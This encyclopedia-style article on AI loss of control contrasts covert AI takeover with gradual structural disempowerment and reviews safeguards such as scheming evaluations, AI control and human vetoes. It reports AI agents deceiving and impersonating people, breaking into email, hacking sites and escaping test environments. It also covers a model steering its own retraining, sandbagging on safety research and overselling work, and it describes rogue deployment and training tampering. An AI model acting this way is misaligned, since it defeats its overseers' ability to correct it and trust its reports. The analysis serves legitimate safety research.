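# Safety measures against covert AI takeover and against the structural disempowerment of people

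## Two ways people could lose control, and the measures aimed at each

In AI safety research, "loss of control" means that people can no longer steer artificial intelligence (AI) systems or the institutions that have come to depend on them. Researchers describe two main ways this could happen. An AI system with aims of its own could take power, or companies, governments and individuals could hand one task after another to AI until their own authority is a formality, without any AI system aiming at that result. To guard against a takeover, researchers have developed ways to examine models, test them for deception and contain them. The proposals for preventing excessive delegation are limits on what AI may decide, human vetoes, competition policy and changes to institutions.

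The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence written for governments, distinguishes "active" from "passive" loss of control. Loss of control is active when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. It is passive when people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or when they stop checking systems because they trust them and nobody requires them to check. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes the same distinction and lists competitive pressure as one cause of this delegation.

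### Covert takeover and structural disempowerment

Covert takeover is a form of active loss of control in which an AI system, or several acting together, deliberately gains control and conceals it while people keep their offices and titles. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI systems that companies run internally, describes how a misaligned system (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended) could make thousands of small adjustments across digital systems at once, slowly changing how an organisation makes decisions and who hears what. The result might look natural and even beneficial to the people watching. An AI could also gain control by persuading leaders, who would stay in their posts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that in a strongly hierarchical government or company, an AI would only have to influence the leaders, since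 they direct everybody else.

Structural disempowerment is people's loss of influence over the economy, the state and culture through many separate acts of delegation to AI, without any AI planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which gave the problem its other name, argues that institutions have served people reasonably well because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part, and that this need will shrink as machines become more competitive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how managers lose authority to AI without anyone meaning to give it up. Once AI-run operations set the pace, firms can keep up only by using more AI, and those that keep their human managers fall behind. Over time, people also lose the skills they would need to take back control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes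 this kind of loss as unintentional, spread over many agents and without a single defining event.

Covert AI takeover and structural disempowerment could look much the same from outside. In either case, ministers could still sign, legislatures vote and boards appoint while the important decisions were made elsewhere. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which employees of AI-run companies spend their days carrying out instructions that robots could carry out if the law allowed it, each employee acting as a "physically embodied rubber stamp". The present is much milder but has some of the same features. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes AI gradually entering American government, including the administration of public services, largely without the public's notice or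 consent.

Delegation does not by itself disempower people, though. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may still have effective decision rights, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They define disempowerment as permanent when people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to restore it. They add that this could happen while people survive and prosper.

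### What "empowerment" and "disempowerment" mean

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) showed in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that humans would not automatically be disempowered if AI systems acquired a great deal of power. Arguments about takeover often stop after showing that AI systems might acquire such power, but "power" has two senses. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do, and *power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. If someone holds illegitimate power over you, you have by definition lost something. But someone can gain power-to without anyone else losing out: a researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains wealth, and the patients gain too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, computing and other resources help with almost any goal. That reason concerns power-to, so anyone who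 concludes from it that humans lose power has confused the two senses.

Filling the gap takes extra premises. An AI might take resources that people need, or it might seek power over people, to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. Bales notes that this second motive holds only if the system is strong enough to dominate people but still weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Even then, trade might serve the system better than force.

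He then separates three things that people could lose:

- *Domination* is subjection to illegitimate power-over.
- *Incapacitation* is the loss of the power to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful activity.
- *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the course of civilisation.

He argues that the last two become much more likely if some AI systems have goals that span long periods and large scales and are never satisfied. He considers the case for expecting such systems speculative and the likelihood of radical disempowerment unsettled.

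Bales wrote about takeover and set aside the case in which widespread AI makes the world too complex for people to shape, though he counts that as disempowerment too. His terms also apply to that case. Covert takeover would involve disenfranchisement and probably domination, since some system would have people doing what it needs. Structural disempowerment could involve disenfranchisement alone, with no AI holding power over anybody. Neither requires incapacitation, at least early on. Grants might arrive faster and hospitals might run better, so falling living standards would be a poor warning sign of either danger.

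*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, the ability to reset goals and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If any of these requirements fails, people have lost some control, whether or not an AI has gained it. Bales makes the converse point that an AI gaining control doesn't necessarily mean people have lost it.

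### How each danger responds to a safeguard

A scheming AI pursues aims its developers did not intend and deliberately hides this from them. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) lists three ingredients: aims that differ from the developer's, consistent pursuit of them across situations, and enough knowledge of its own circumstances to act on. Such a system reacts to safeguards, so if deception disappears from view after developers train against it, they cannot tell from the model's visible behavior whether they removed the deception or taught the model to hide it better. OpenAI, Apollo's partner in that work, raises the same problem about its own models.

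Drift can weaken a safeguard without anyone studying how to get around it. Suppose an official must read every file before signing. A schemer would learn which drafts the official lets through and write accordingly. Under drift, the backlog grows, a budget round removes two posts, and reading time falls from thirty minutes to three, but the agency still complies with the rule. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist such pressures to lose out eventually to those who give in. They also expect companies that profit from automation to lobby for more of it, so drift is not entirely without opponents. But these companies are a familiar kind of adversary, and they are outside the system that drafts the files.

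The two dangers therefore set different standards of proof for safeguards. Those against scheming have to work in the worst case, against an AI system that may understand them, while those against drift have to last through ten ordinary years of cost-cutting and impatience. Recovery also differs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* calls a system that actively resists correction "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that is merely unpredictable. Drift involves no such resistance, though lost skills and dismantled departments also take years to rebuild.

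*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a case that falls between the two. It argues that even an AI with a correctly specified goal of human welfare would undervalue people's ability to overrule it, and so would tend to erode that ability. As in a takeover, a single system erodes people's control, but it has no misaligned goal for anyone to discover.

### The measures

Three of the measures concern the AI system itself. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to learn what it represents and aims at. It can reveal an aim only if the aim leaves a trace inside the model that researchers can recognise. Developers and customers would then know more about a system before they trust it with a task.

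A scheming evaluation tests whether a model deceives when it has a motive and an opportunity. Apollo Research, for example, puts models in situations where covert action would help them reach a goal, but never instructs them to act covertly. The method relies on a model behaving in the test roughly as it would in use, which is doubtful when the model can recognise a test. The results would change which models a company releases and what permissions it gives them.

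AI control means running a model under restrictions and monitoring on the assumption that it may be disloyal. A developer might limit which tools the model can use, have a second model read everything it writes, and send suspicious items to a person. These measures limit what a disloyal model can do without changing its loyalty. They assume that the monitors can spot a harmful act even when nobody can spot the aim behind it.

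The other four measures act on the people and organisations around the system. A delegation limit is a rule that limits AI authority by barring AI systems from making certain decisions or holding certain assets or powers. It assumes that lawmakers can identify in advance which ones matter, and that organisations that obey the rule can survive alongside rivals that don't.

Under a human veto, a named person must be able to stop or reverse an AI decision before it takes effect. When the veto works, someone the public can hold to account makes the final decision. But it depends on that person having the time, knowledge and nerve to use it. The known obstacle is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly.

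Competition policy covers the rules on mergers, market power and dealings between firms. Using it as a safeguard assumes that dependence on a few suppliers, or a race between rivals, pushes people to delegate more to AI than they would like. The policy could make suppliers easier to replace, or let firms agree on common standards so that none loses business by keeping people in charge.

Institutional redesign means changing how agencies, courts, legislatures and companies work so that they stay accountable to people even when they no longer need human labour. Examples are appeal bodies with their own staff, regular exercises in working without AI, and published measures of how much influence people still have. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring this influence, strengthening it, and preventing AI from gaining too much. Redesign depends on institutions still being able to reform themselves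 while they rely on AI.

### A grants agency that overrules its AI 20 times a year

Suppose a public agency makes 10,000 grant decisions a year. An AI drafts nearly all of them, and an official signs each one. In a typical year, officials overrule 20, or one in 500. Have people lost control of the agency's decisions?

If *e* is the share of drafts that the agency would want changed if it knew everything about them, and *d* is the share of those that officials catch, then the number of overrulings is 10,000 × *e* × *d*. From a record of 20 overrulings, we can infer only that *e* × *d* = 0.002, which could be true of very different agencies.

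- *Harmless competence.* The AI makes 20 mistakes a year. Officials read carefully and catch them all (*e* = 0.002, *d* = 1).
- *Passive drift.* The AI makes 400 mistakes. Officials read one file in twenty properly and sign the rest, so they catch about 20 (*e* = 0.04, *d* = 0.05).
- *Hidden aim.* The AI makes 20 ordinary mistakes, which careful officials catch. It also tilts 150 close calls towards projects that would install the same AI in other agencies. Each tilted draft is defensible taken singly, so officials reverse none of them (*e* = 0.017, *d* ≈ 0.12).

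All three hypotheses predict about 20 overrulings a year, give or take four or five, so a count in that range should not change the odds between them. A higher count would not help much to distinguish them either, because a schemer could leave obvious mistakes for officials to find. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, makes a related point about individual users, that deference to an AI is not inherently a problem or a sign of disempowerment.

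The agency therefore has to look elsewhere. The table gives each measure a concrete form and shows what it would probably turn up.

| Measure, as the agency might apply it | Hidden aim | Harmless competence | Passive drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: researchers examine the model | Perhaps a trace of the favoured projects | No such trace | No such trace |
| Scheming evaluation: a test in which tilting a decision pays | Tilting, or a clean result if the model recognises the test | Clean result | Clean result |
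| AI control: a second model checks all drafts | Perhaps 150 close calls leaning one way | About 20 scattered mistakes, all known | About 400 scattered mistakes, 380 of them new |
| Delegation limit: officials decide 1,000 random cases without a draft | About 15 fewer tilted decisions, easy to miss | Similar decisions, more slowly | Backlog and inconsistent decisions |
| Human veto: managers plant 100 flawed drafts | Officials catch nearly all | Officials catch nearly all | Officials catch about 5 |
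| Competition policy: a rival supplier's AI drafts the same cases | Disagreements that favour one group, unless both AIs share the aim | Few disagreements | Many disagreements that staff cannot judge |
| Institutional redesign: an independent panel hears appeals | Few successes, perhaps clustered among the favoured projects' rivals | Few successes | Many successes, of all kinds |

The planted drafts are the most conclusive test in the table, because the managers know in advance what officials should find. If an office catches only 5 out of 100, its officials are not checking, however good its AI is. No test for a hidden aim is as conclusive. A clean result on a scheming evaluation could come from an honest model or from a dishonest one that recognized the test. The planted drafts don't reveal a hidden aim either, since officials at the agency with the disloyal AI check carefully and pass.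 An agency can also have both problems, in which case the AI can most easily put its slanted files among those that officials don't read.

Drift can also happen without the 400 mistakes. The AI could get every case right by the agency's current criteria after the officials who understood those criteria have retired. Auditors reviewing past decisions would find nothing wrong. But the agency would have lost the ability, in Chin and colleagues' terms, to reset its goals, and it would learn this only when a new minister changed the criteria and nobody at the agency could tell whether the new awards met them.

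## The case for putting hidden AI disloyalty first

Ryan Greenblatt and Tom Davidson both think civilisation should tackle hidden AI disloyalty before the structural disempowerment of people. An agency would face the same choice on a smaller scale if it had a disloyal AI and officials who no longer read the files. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and Davidson has written about how AI could help small groups seize power.

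Davidson and Greenblatt both replied to Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson concluded that the convincing versions of structural disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. He therefore considers it a useful way of looking at those two dangers, but doubts that it is an important danger of its own. Greenblatt doubted that everyone would lose control if each AI reliably served the person it worked for. He also thought that most of the remedies Kulveit and colleagues discuss would do little against a misaligned AI that seeks power, the only threat he thought could very plausibly disempower everyone.

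The case for putting hidden AI disloyalty first is largely about timing. People might discover a takeover too late to reverse it, and a powerful AI would resist their attempts to correct it. Structural disempowerment would happen gradually and leave people time to respond, but only if the AI systems they turned to for help were loyal.

### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Paul Christiano gave the most prominent recent version of this worry in the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which he called his most important sentence. He defines a takeover, Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026),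 as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and a president who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This definition covers covert takeover, since it doesn't require violence or that people notice.

Training can reward a model for hiding its mistakes, because raters can judge only what they see of an answer. More capable models find more ways to hide them. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), this is why Christiano and Hinton call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) a temporary band-aid. Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the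 agent hid the evidence, set up a second agent to pose as a user and vouch for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

That agent deceived a person to finish a task people had given it. A takeover would also require an aim that outlasts the task and a recognition that people who can retrain the system or switch it off stand in its way. Davidson similarly thinks an AI could game its rewards without seeking power in the wider world, and that such an AI would have no reason to keep covering its tracks once it had its reward. So the incident is good evidence that current agents can deceive and impersonate people to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that training will give them a lasting aim.

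### Discovering a takeover too late

Greenblatt has described how people could miss a takeover even at the company where it began. Suppose an AI developer hands its research over to its own models, which write nearly all the code and run experiments faster than the staff can follow. A misaligned model could use some of the company's computing power unmonitored, which Greenblatt calls a rogue deployment. It could also tamper with the training of its successors so that they share its aims instead of the company's. The staff might be wrong even about which programs had run. The research would appear to be going well, and the first unmistakable sign of trouble might come after the successors were at work in ministries and banks.

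Christiano doubts that people would respond well to earlier signs. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things "are starting to go off the rails". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz restates this as a failure to notice until it is too late, which is a stronger claim than Christiano's.

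Even in an obvious emergency, people might not agree on the cause. Christiano warned in a lecture that an AI could recruit human allies and spread confusion while a government tried to shut it down, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. Ordinary people would not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies. Stopping halfway would also be dangerous, because a rival could steal a model that its developer was holding back. Christiano therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security. He told Patel that this would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. He admits that few people share his view, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

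The events of 2026 are partial evidence against the idea that the first clear sign would come too late. People discovered that agents had misbehaved well before any of those agents could have taken over anything. A swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and outside researchers investigated, including Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. The incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get", according to Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026). Greenblatt's own reasoning gives some hope of further warnings. A misaligned AI would gain strength by waiting, but it might act early because its developer could replace it with a newer model that had different aims, and an early attempt is more likely to fail where people can see it.

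But a warning helps only the people who hear about it. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. They impersonated an administrator by replacing a Latin letter in the username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did. The record is also skewed because it includes only incidents that came to light. A takeover that nobody sees coming therefore remains possible, but the record so far doesn't suggest that it is the most likely course.

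### Resistance to correction

Davidson expects powerful AIs, or people using them to seize power, to push so hard for a takeover that resistance could fail even with some warning. Greenblatt adds that AIs could conspire more easily than people, because an AI could work with copies of itself instead of recruiting others who might reveal the plot. It might also be far more careful about security.

Current models give mixed evidence on whether AIs would resist. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects several cases of "sparks of scheming". Anthropic's Fable 5.2 tried to steer its own training to preserve its values, whereas the Chinese model GLM-5.3 reasoned that training must not reinforce resistance to shutdown. N8 Programs sees no nefarious goal behind such behaviour. That is limited comfort in Fable's case, because a model that protects its values from retraining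 would also protect mistaken ones.

Drift has no such opponent, though it does have defenders. To test his own view, Davidson wrote the most persuasive story of drift he could. In the story, people who gain from handing over control come to see warnings as attacks on their status. Developers lose interest in research that would make them look bad, and governments adopt ideologies that justify deploying AI as fast as their rivals do. Nobody intends to disempower humanity, but many people defend choices that together have that effect. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought change on that scale was unlikely.

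Jan Kulveit, first author on the gradual disempowerment paper, offers the British crown as a precedent. The revenue service still collects taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch has almost no say in them. The crown's loss of power was less peaceful than this example suggests. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne, even though both could see that they were losing power.

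Even so, the defenders of drift are easier to beat than a scheming AI, because a company that loses a vote on limiting delegation to AI will usually comply. Davidson's ranking is therefore right about the worst case, but drift may still be hard to reverse once enough people depend on it.

### Whether work on drift can wait

Davidson infers that much of the work on drift can wait because drift is slow. Once it has begun, people will understand the problem far better than they can now, and they will have powerful AI to help them. In the extreme case, where everyone is losing control, everyone will also have a strong reason to stop it.

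Davidson also argues that the conditions for drift probably wouldn't last. Drift without a takeover requires AI systems that serve people somewhat badly for years yet never seek power. During those years, developers could have millions of AI systems research alignment. If those systems were loyal enough to make progress, each generation would be better aligned than the last, but if they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be a takeover after all. Davidson accepts that middling loyalty might persist, for instance because nobody can specify well enough what people would want in very complex matters, but he thinks this is less likely.

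Waiting is safe only if people recognise the problem early enough to complete a remedy while it can still work. In a covert takeover, they may not recognise the problem until it is too late for any remedy to work. Davidson's argument amounts to saying that, for drift, people will recognise the problem early, a remedy will still work late in the process, and AI help will shorten the time it takes.

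There is reason to doubt that *n* is early. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that in the short run the change will probably look very good for the average person, with cheaper goods and better services. A long and comfortable period might follow, in which people have lost influence but face no further pressure. They would know that machines ran things but wouldn't regard it as a problem. He expects the frightening phase only later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource becomes scarce.

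The deadline *r* could also pass without anyone noticing. Suppose the last officials at a grants agency who can judge an application unaided will retire in year 10, and they need four years to train successors. The agency must then start by year 6. If a minister discovers the problem in year 8, the training would finish in year 12, two years too late, even though everything happened in the open and nobody opposed the training. An AI tutor might shorten the training or replace the retired officials as teachers. But the new officials would then have learned from an AI how to check the AI, which is reassuring only if the tutor is trustworthy.

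Researchers quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) argue for preparing now. The example suggests that they and Davidson can both be right about different parts of the work. Detailed plans for institutions will probably be better if people draw them up later, because nobody can yet describe the economy those institutions will operate in. But an agency can't make up later for letting its last competent officials leave, or for never recording how well they decided without AI.

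### Advice and measurements from a disloyal AI

Davidson's case for waiting depends on loyal help from AI, since he says people could use powerful AI against drift only in the absence of severe misalignment. If the AI were scheming, governments that asked it how to restore human control would get advice that served its own aims. It would also help calculate the measures of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track. An appeal body might receive summaries that left out whatever reflected badly on the system under review. This is a reason to put hidden disloyalty first that doesn't depend on which danger is bigger, because loyal AI would make it easier to repair institutions later, and running institutions well isn't enough to make an AI loyal.

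Alignment research is exposed to the same problem. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving AI, but people would then be relying on work from systems whose loyalty was in question. N8 Programs takes a small example of how this could go wrong from one of OpenAI's own reports, in which the model GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. Such behaviour can leave developers with worse safety research than they believe they have, even if it isn't part of a larger plan.

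In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt describes a more ordinary version of the problem from his daily work. He reports that models do sloppy work and oversell it, especially on tasks that are hard to check. He cautions that he often gives them such tasks, which probably makes the fault more common and easier to see in his case.

An AI that oversells its work could spoil a ministry's statistics even without scheming. The defence is people who can check the work independently, but drift tends to remove them. So developers need competent, unhurried people to find out whether an AI is loyal, just as institutions need loyal AI to get honest advice on their reforms.

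### Structural pressure as a cause of takeover

Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, gave a related answer to critics who considered takeover the more serious threat. He said that much of his interest in gradual disempowerment comes from his belief that it makes a takeover more likely. Races between developers are a familiar example, since a company that fears its rivals has a reason to shorten its safety tests. Douglas thinks structural pressure has the same effect more generally. He acknowledged that the paper did not work out this connection in much detail.

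A hospital that gives an AI access to all its systems to save money makes takeover easier for an AI with hidden aims, and so does a bank that stops reviewing its AI's transactions because its competitors have stopped. Both may be as careful as others in their industry. If enough organisations do the same, such an AI could gain control with less skill and less risk of discovery.

Christiano's account supports Douglas here. Christiano told his Toronto audience that the attitude "if I don't do this, someone else will" could start a race to the bottom among developers. According to Gibbs, Christiano is especially worried that the United States might conclude that further development was unsafe only after an adversary had obtained the technology. American leaders would then have to choose between continuing development they considered dangerous and stopping while another country went on. The AI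 may eventually take control in that scenario because competition between people stops them from preventing it.

If Douglas is right, even someone who cares only about takeover has reason to reduce the pressure to delegate. But Greenblatt's complaint about the paper's remedies limits this argument. An agreement that let AI developers slow down together would bear directly on the risk of takeover, while a rule that kept people in charge of grants would do so only if the grant-making agency's powers were useful to a scheming AI. Duvenaud doesn't dispute that takeover deserves more attention than it gets. He has written that work on the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, is still underfunded in absolute terms, and that gradual disempowerment is much less "shovel-ready" as a field.

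### Handing decisions to a loyal AI

Davidson also rejects the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI could do better on every count. It could even increase people's effective control by handling problems they couldn't handle alone. Keeping such an AI out of important decisions might be a grave mistake, much like leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old. On this view, safety measures are meant to make outcomes reflect what people want, and human decision-makers are one means to that end.

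If Davidson is right, the case for putting disloyalty first becomes stronger, because whether delegating decisions to an AI is a disaster or an improvement would depend on the AI's loyalty. People might still object to the loss of self-government. Christiano said in his lecture that even if nobody died, a takeover would be a sort of end of human sovereignty and self-determination. He was talking about systems that pursue their own goals and that nobody can stop, so he and Davidson don't directly disagree. But people who value self-government for its own sake may want to keep making some decisions even when a loyal AI would make them better. Others could accept Davidson's view and still insist on being able to take the decisions back, since their wishes may change and the AI may turn out to be less loyal than it seemed.

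Davidson's argument applies once there is strong evidence that an AI is deeply aligned, but organisations under competitive pressure may not wait for that evidence. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a more gradual approach, in which people trust AIs fully with some tasks while keeping control over others. For example, the grants agency could let its AI renew routine awards and leave new programmes to officials. Redwood Research also considers deferring to AIs in some domains where their work is hard to check, while people keep doing the work elsewhere. AI help would be most valuable in those domains, but Greenblatt finds that today's models also oversell their work the most there.

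## The case for giving institutions their own remedies

Davidson's case for waiting assumes that people with loyal AI could repair their institutions later. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that loyal AI is enough, because they think the economy, the state and culture could gradually stop serving people even if every AI system did what its operator asked. They therefore apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines, and call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They claim only that depending on people keeps today's institutions from doing this much worse, not that they do it fairly or even especially well.

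### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions on purpose by voting, striking, boycotting companies or choosing what to buy. They also steer them without meaning to, because factories, armies and tax offices can't run without human labour and thought, and whoever runs them has to keep enough people healthy, trained and willing to turn up. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

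If AI does the work instead, institutions no longer depend on people, and people lose much of their ability to steer them deliberately. Workers can't pressure an employer by striking if it doesn't need them, and a boycott works only if customers have money to withhold. People could still vote, but a government that could ignore the result with few consequences would have less reason to respect it. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, such as addictive content, AI could also pursue that reward more effectively than people do.

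Wages give people influence over what the economy produces. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and most consumers get their money by working, so companies mostly make what people want. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for the new tasks too, and they expect companies to stop training people for any job they plan to automate. In their simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. If that is right, rising pay would not show that workers were safe.

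States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Governments that wanted educated workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Police officers who come from the population can also refuse to fire on it. The paper compares a highly automated state to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. The rulers of a rentier state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give everyone else little say. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Norway has a great deal of oil money and a healthy democracy. However, Norway was a democracy before it found the oil and still depends on its citizens' work and taxes.

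The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems can write, recommend and read material themselves, so a harmful idea might spread without needing healthy people to carry it. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This shows a pattern passing from one model to another, but people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining, so it is only weak evidence that culture could spread without people.

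Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The argument from dependence supports the relative kind fairly directly, but the absolute kind would also require people to lose their property or the state's protection.

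### How trouble in one institution spreads

Governments regulate companies, voters replace governments, and public opinion influences both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections transmit harmful influence just as well as helpful influence, so a failure in one place may not be easy to correct from another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes. An AI company could similarly replace half its staff, spend some of the savings on lobbying for looser rules, and then use the looser rules to replace the rest. Its former employees would have less money to oppose the next change.

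The same connections could also keep institutions healthy, since people start out with most of the money and all of the votes. The reason given for expecting institutions to weaken instead is that companies, ministries and individuals all face the same temptation to delegate to AI, so the institutions that ought to correct one another would weaken together. This seems most convincing for companies, which can lose customers to a more automated rival within months. Governments compete mainly with other governments, and that competition is usually slower, except in military matters.

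*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the argument to how institutions set priorities. If AI systems allocate resources to whatever is most conspicuous at the moment, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, and managers remove it. People then lose the ability to deliberate well, which makes removing the remaining deliberation look reasonable too. Eventually nobody is competent to contest a decision. On this account, adding a human review committee does little good while managers still regard it as a burden.

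### Measuring how much influence people still have

Kulveit and colleagues sort their remedies into four groups, and the first is measurement. They want statisticians to record AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and ordinary capital. They also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. For culture, researchers could measure how much widely read or watched material people still create. For politics, they could track the complexity of legislation, the use of AI in courts and policymaking, and whether elections and consultations still change what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues also want early warnings of harmful feedback loops between institutions, such as growing use of AI in lobbying.

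AI's share of GDP would be hard to calculate. Suppose a lawyer used to draft two contracts a day and now drafts ten with an AI. The lawyer couldn't produce the extra eight alone, and perhaps the AI couldn't either, so any division of the fee between them is partly arbitrary. A statistics office could count what firms pay for AI services instead. That figure would fall whenever AI became cheaper, even if AI was making more of the decisions.

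Researchers took up the problem in 2026 but didn't settle it. Sienicki and Sienicki place human influence on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective influence). They acknowledge that a single number doesn't show who holds the influence or which decisions people can still contest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Researchers might then detect it with long-term studies or time-series forecasting methods. This call for a definition came almost a year and a half after Kulveit and colleagues published, which suggests the field is still far from a working measure. *Who's in Charge?* starts with individual users, whose distorted judgements could add up if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone.

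The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is the nearest thing to an existing gauge. Pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

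The number depends on the definition. On another official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, labour received 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). That measure was 66.2% in late 1960, according to a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Both measures have reached record lows, so the fall is real under either definition.

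Whether AI caused it is much less clear. Pay and benefits fell from 58% of gross domestic income in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and AI can't explain most of that fall. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, that the productivity gains behind the divergence between pay and profits largely came before the AI boom. Roytburg attributes those gains to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. But S&P Global (2026) reports that AI has been a leading contributor since the pandemic, as companies have invested in data centres and delayed hiring.

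The latest year gives the second view some support. Workers' share of gross domestic income fell by 6.6 percentage points in the 45 years to 2025 and by another 1.8 points in the following year, about twelve times the earlier average pace. But one year is a short period, and statisticians often revise these figures. Gross domestic income also includes taxes on production and imports, such as tariffs, so higher tariff revenue can lower the workers' share even without automation.

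Nor does a lower labour share mean that shareholders pocketed the difference. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, compared growth in several kinds of US income between early 2015 and early 2026:

| Kind of income | Growth |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 68% |
| Rental income, including the rent homeowners would get if they let their homes | 92% |
| Taxes on production and imports | 87% |
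| Dividends and interest | 52% |
| Profits that companies kept | 168% |

Long is right that these figures undercut the simplest story about greedy shareholders, but they are less reassuring about human influence. Homeowners can't bargain with an employer by withholding the imputed rent on their houses. And managers decide how to use the profits that companies keep, or AI systems do if managers let them.

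The labour share also imperfectly reflects how much institutions need people. An employee who approves whatever an AI drafts adds to the labour share without influencing anything, while a pensioner who lives on investments may have considerable influence. The 50% line has no special meaning either. Daco doesn't regard it as a floor, and Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping point among their open questions. Using a different dataset, they also describe the US labour share as remarkably stable, at around 60% for over a century. But the official measures had been falling for decades before modern AI, so a further fall isn't enough to identify AI as the cause.

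### Limits and taxes on AI

The second group of remedies would stop AI systems from gaining too much influence. It includes mandatory human oversight and delegation limits, such as a ban on AI systems owning assets. Under that ban, an AI could trade shares for a client but never for itself, so every asset would still belong to a person or an organisation that people own. However, the client could still follow all of the AI's advice.

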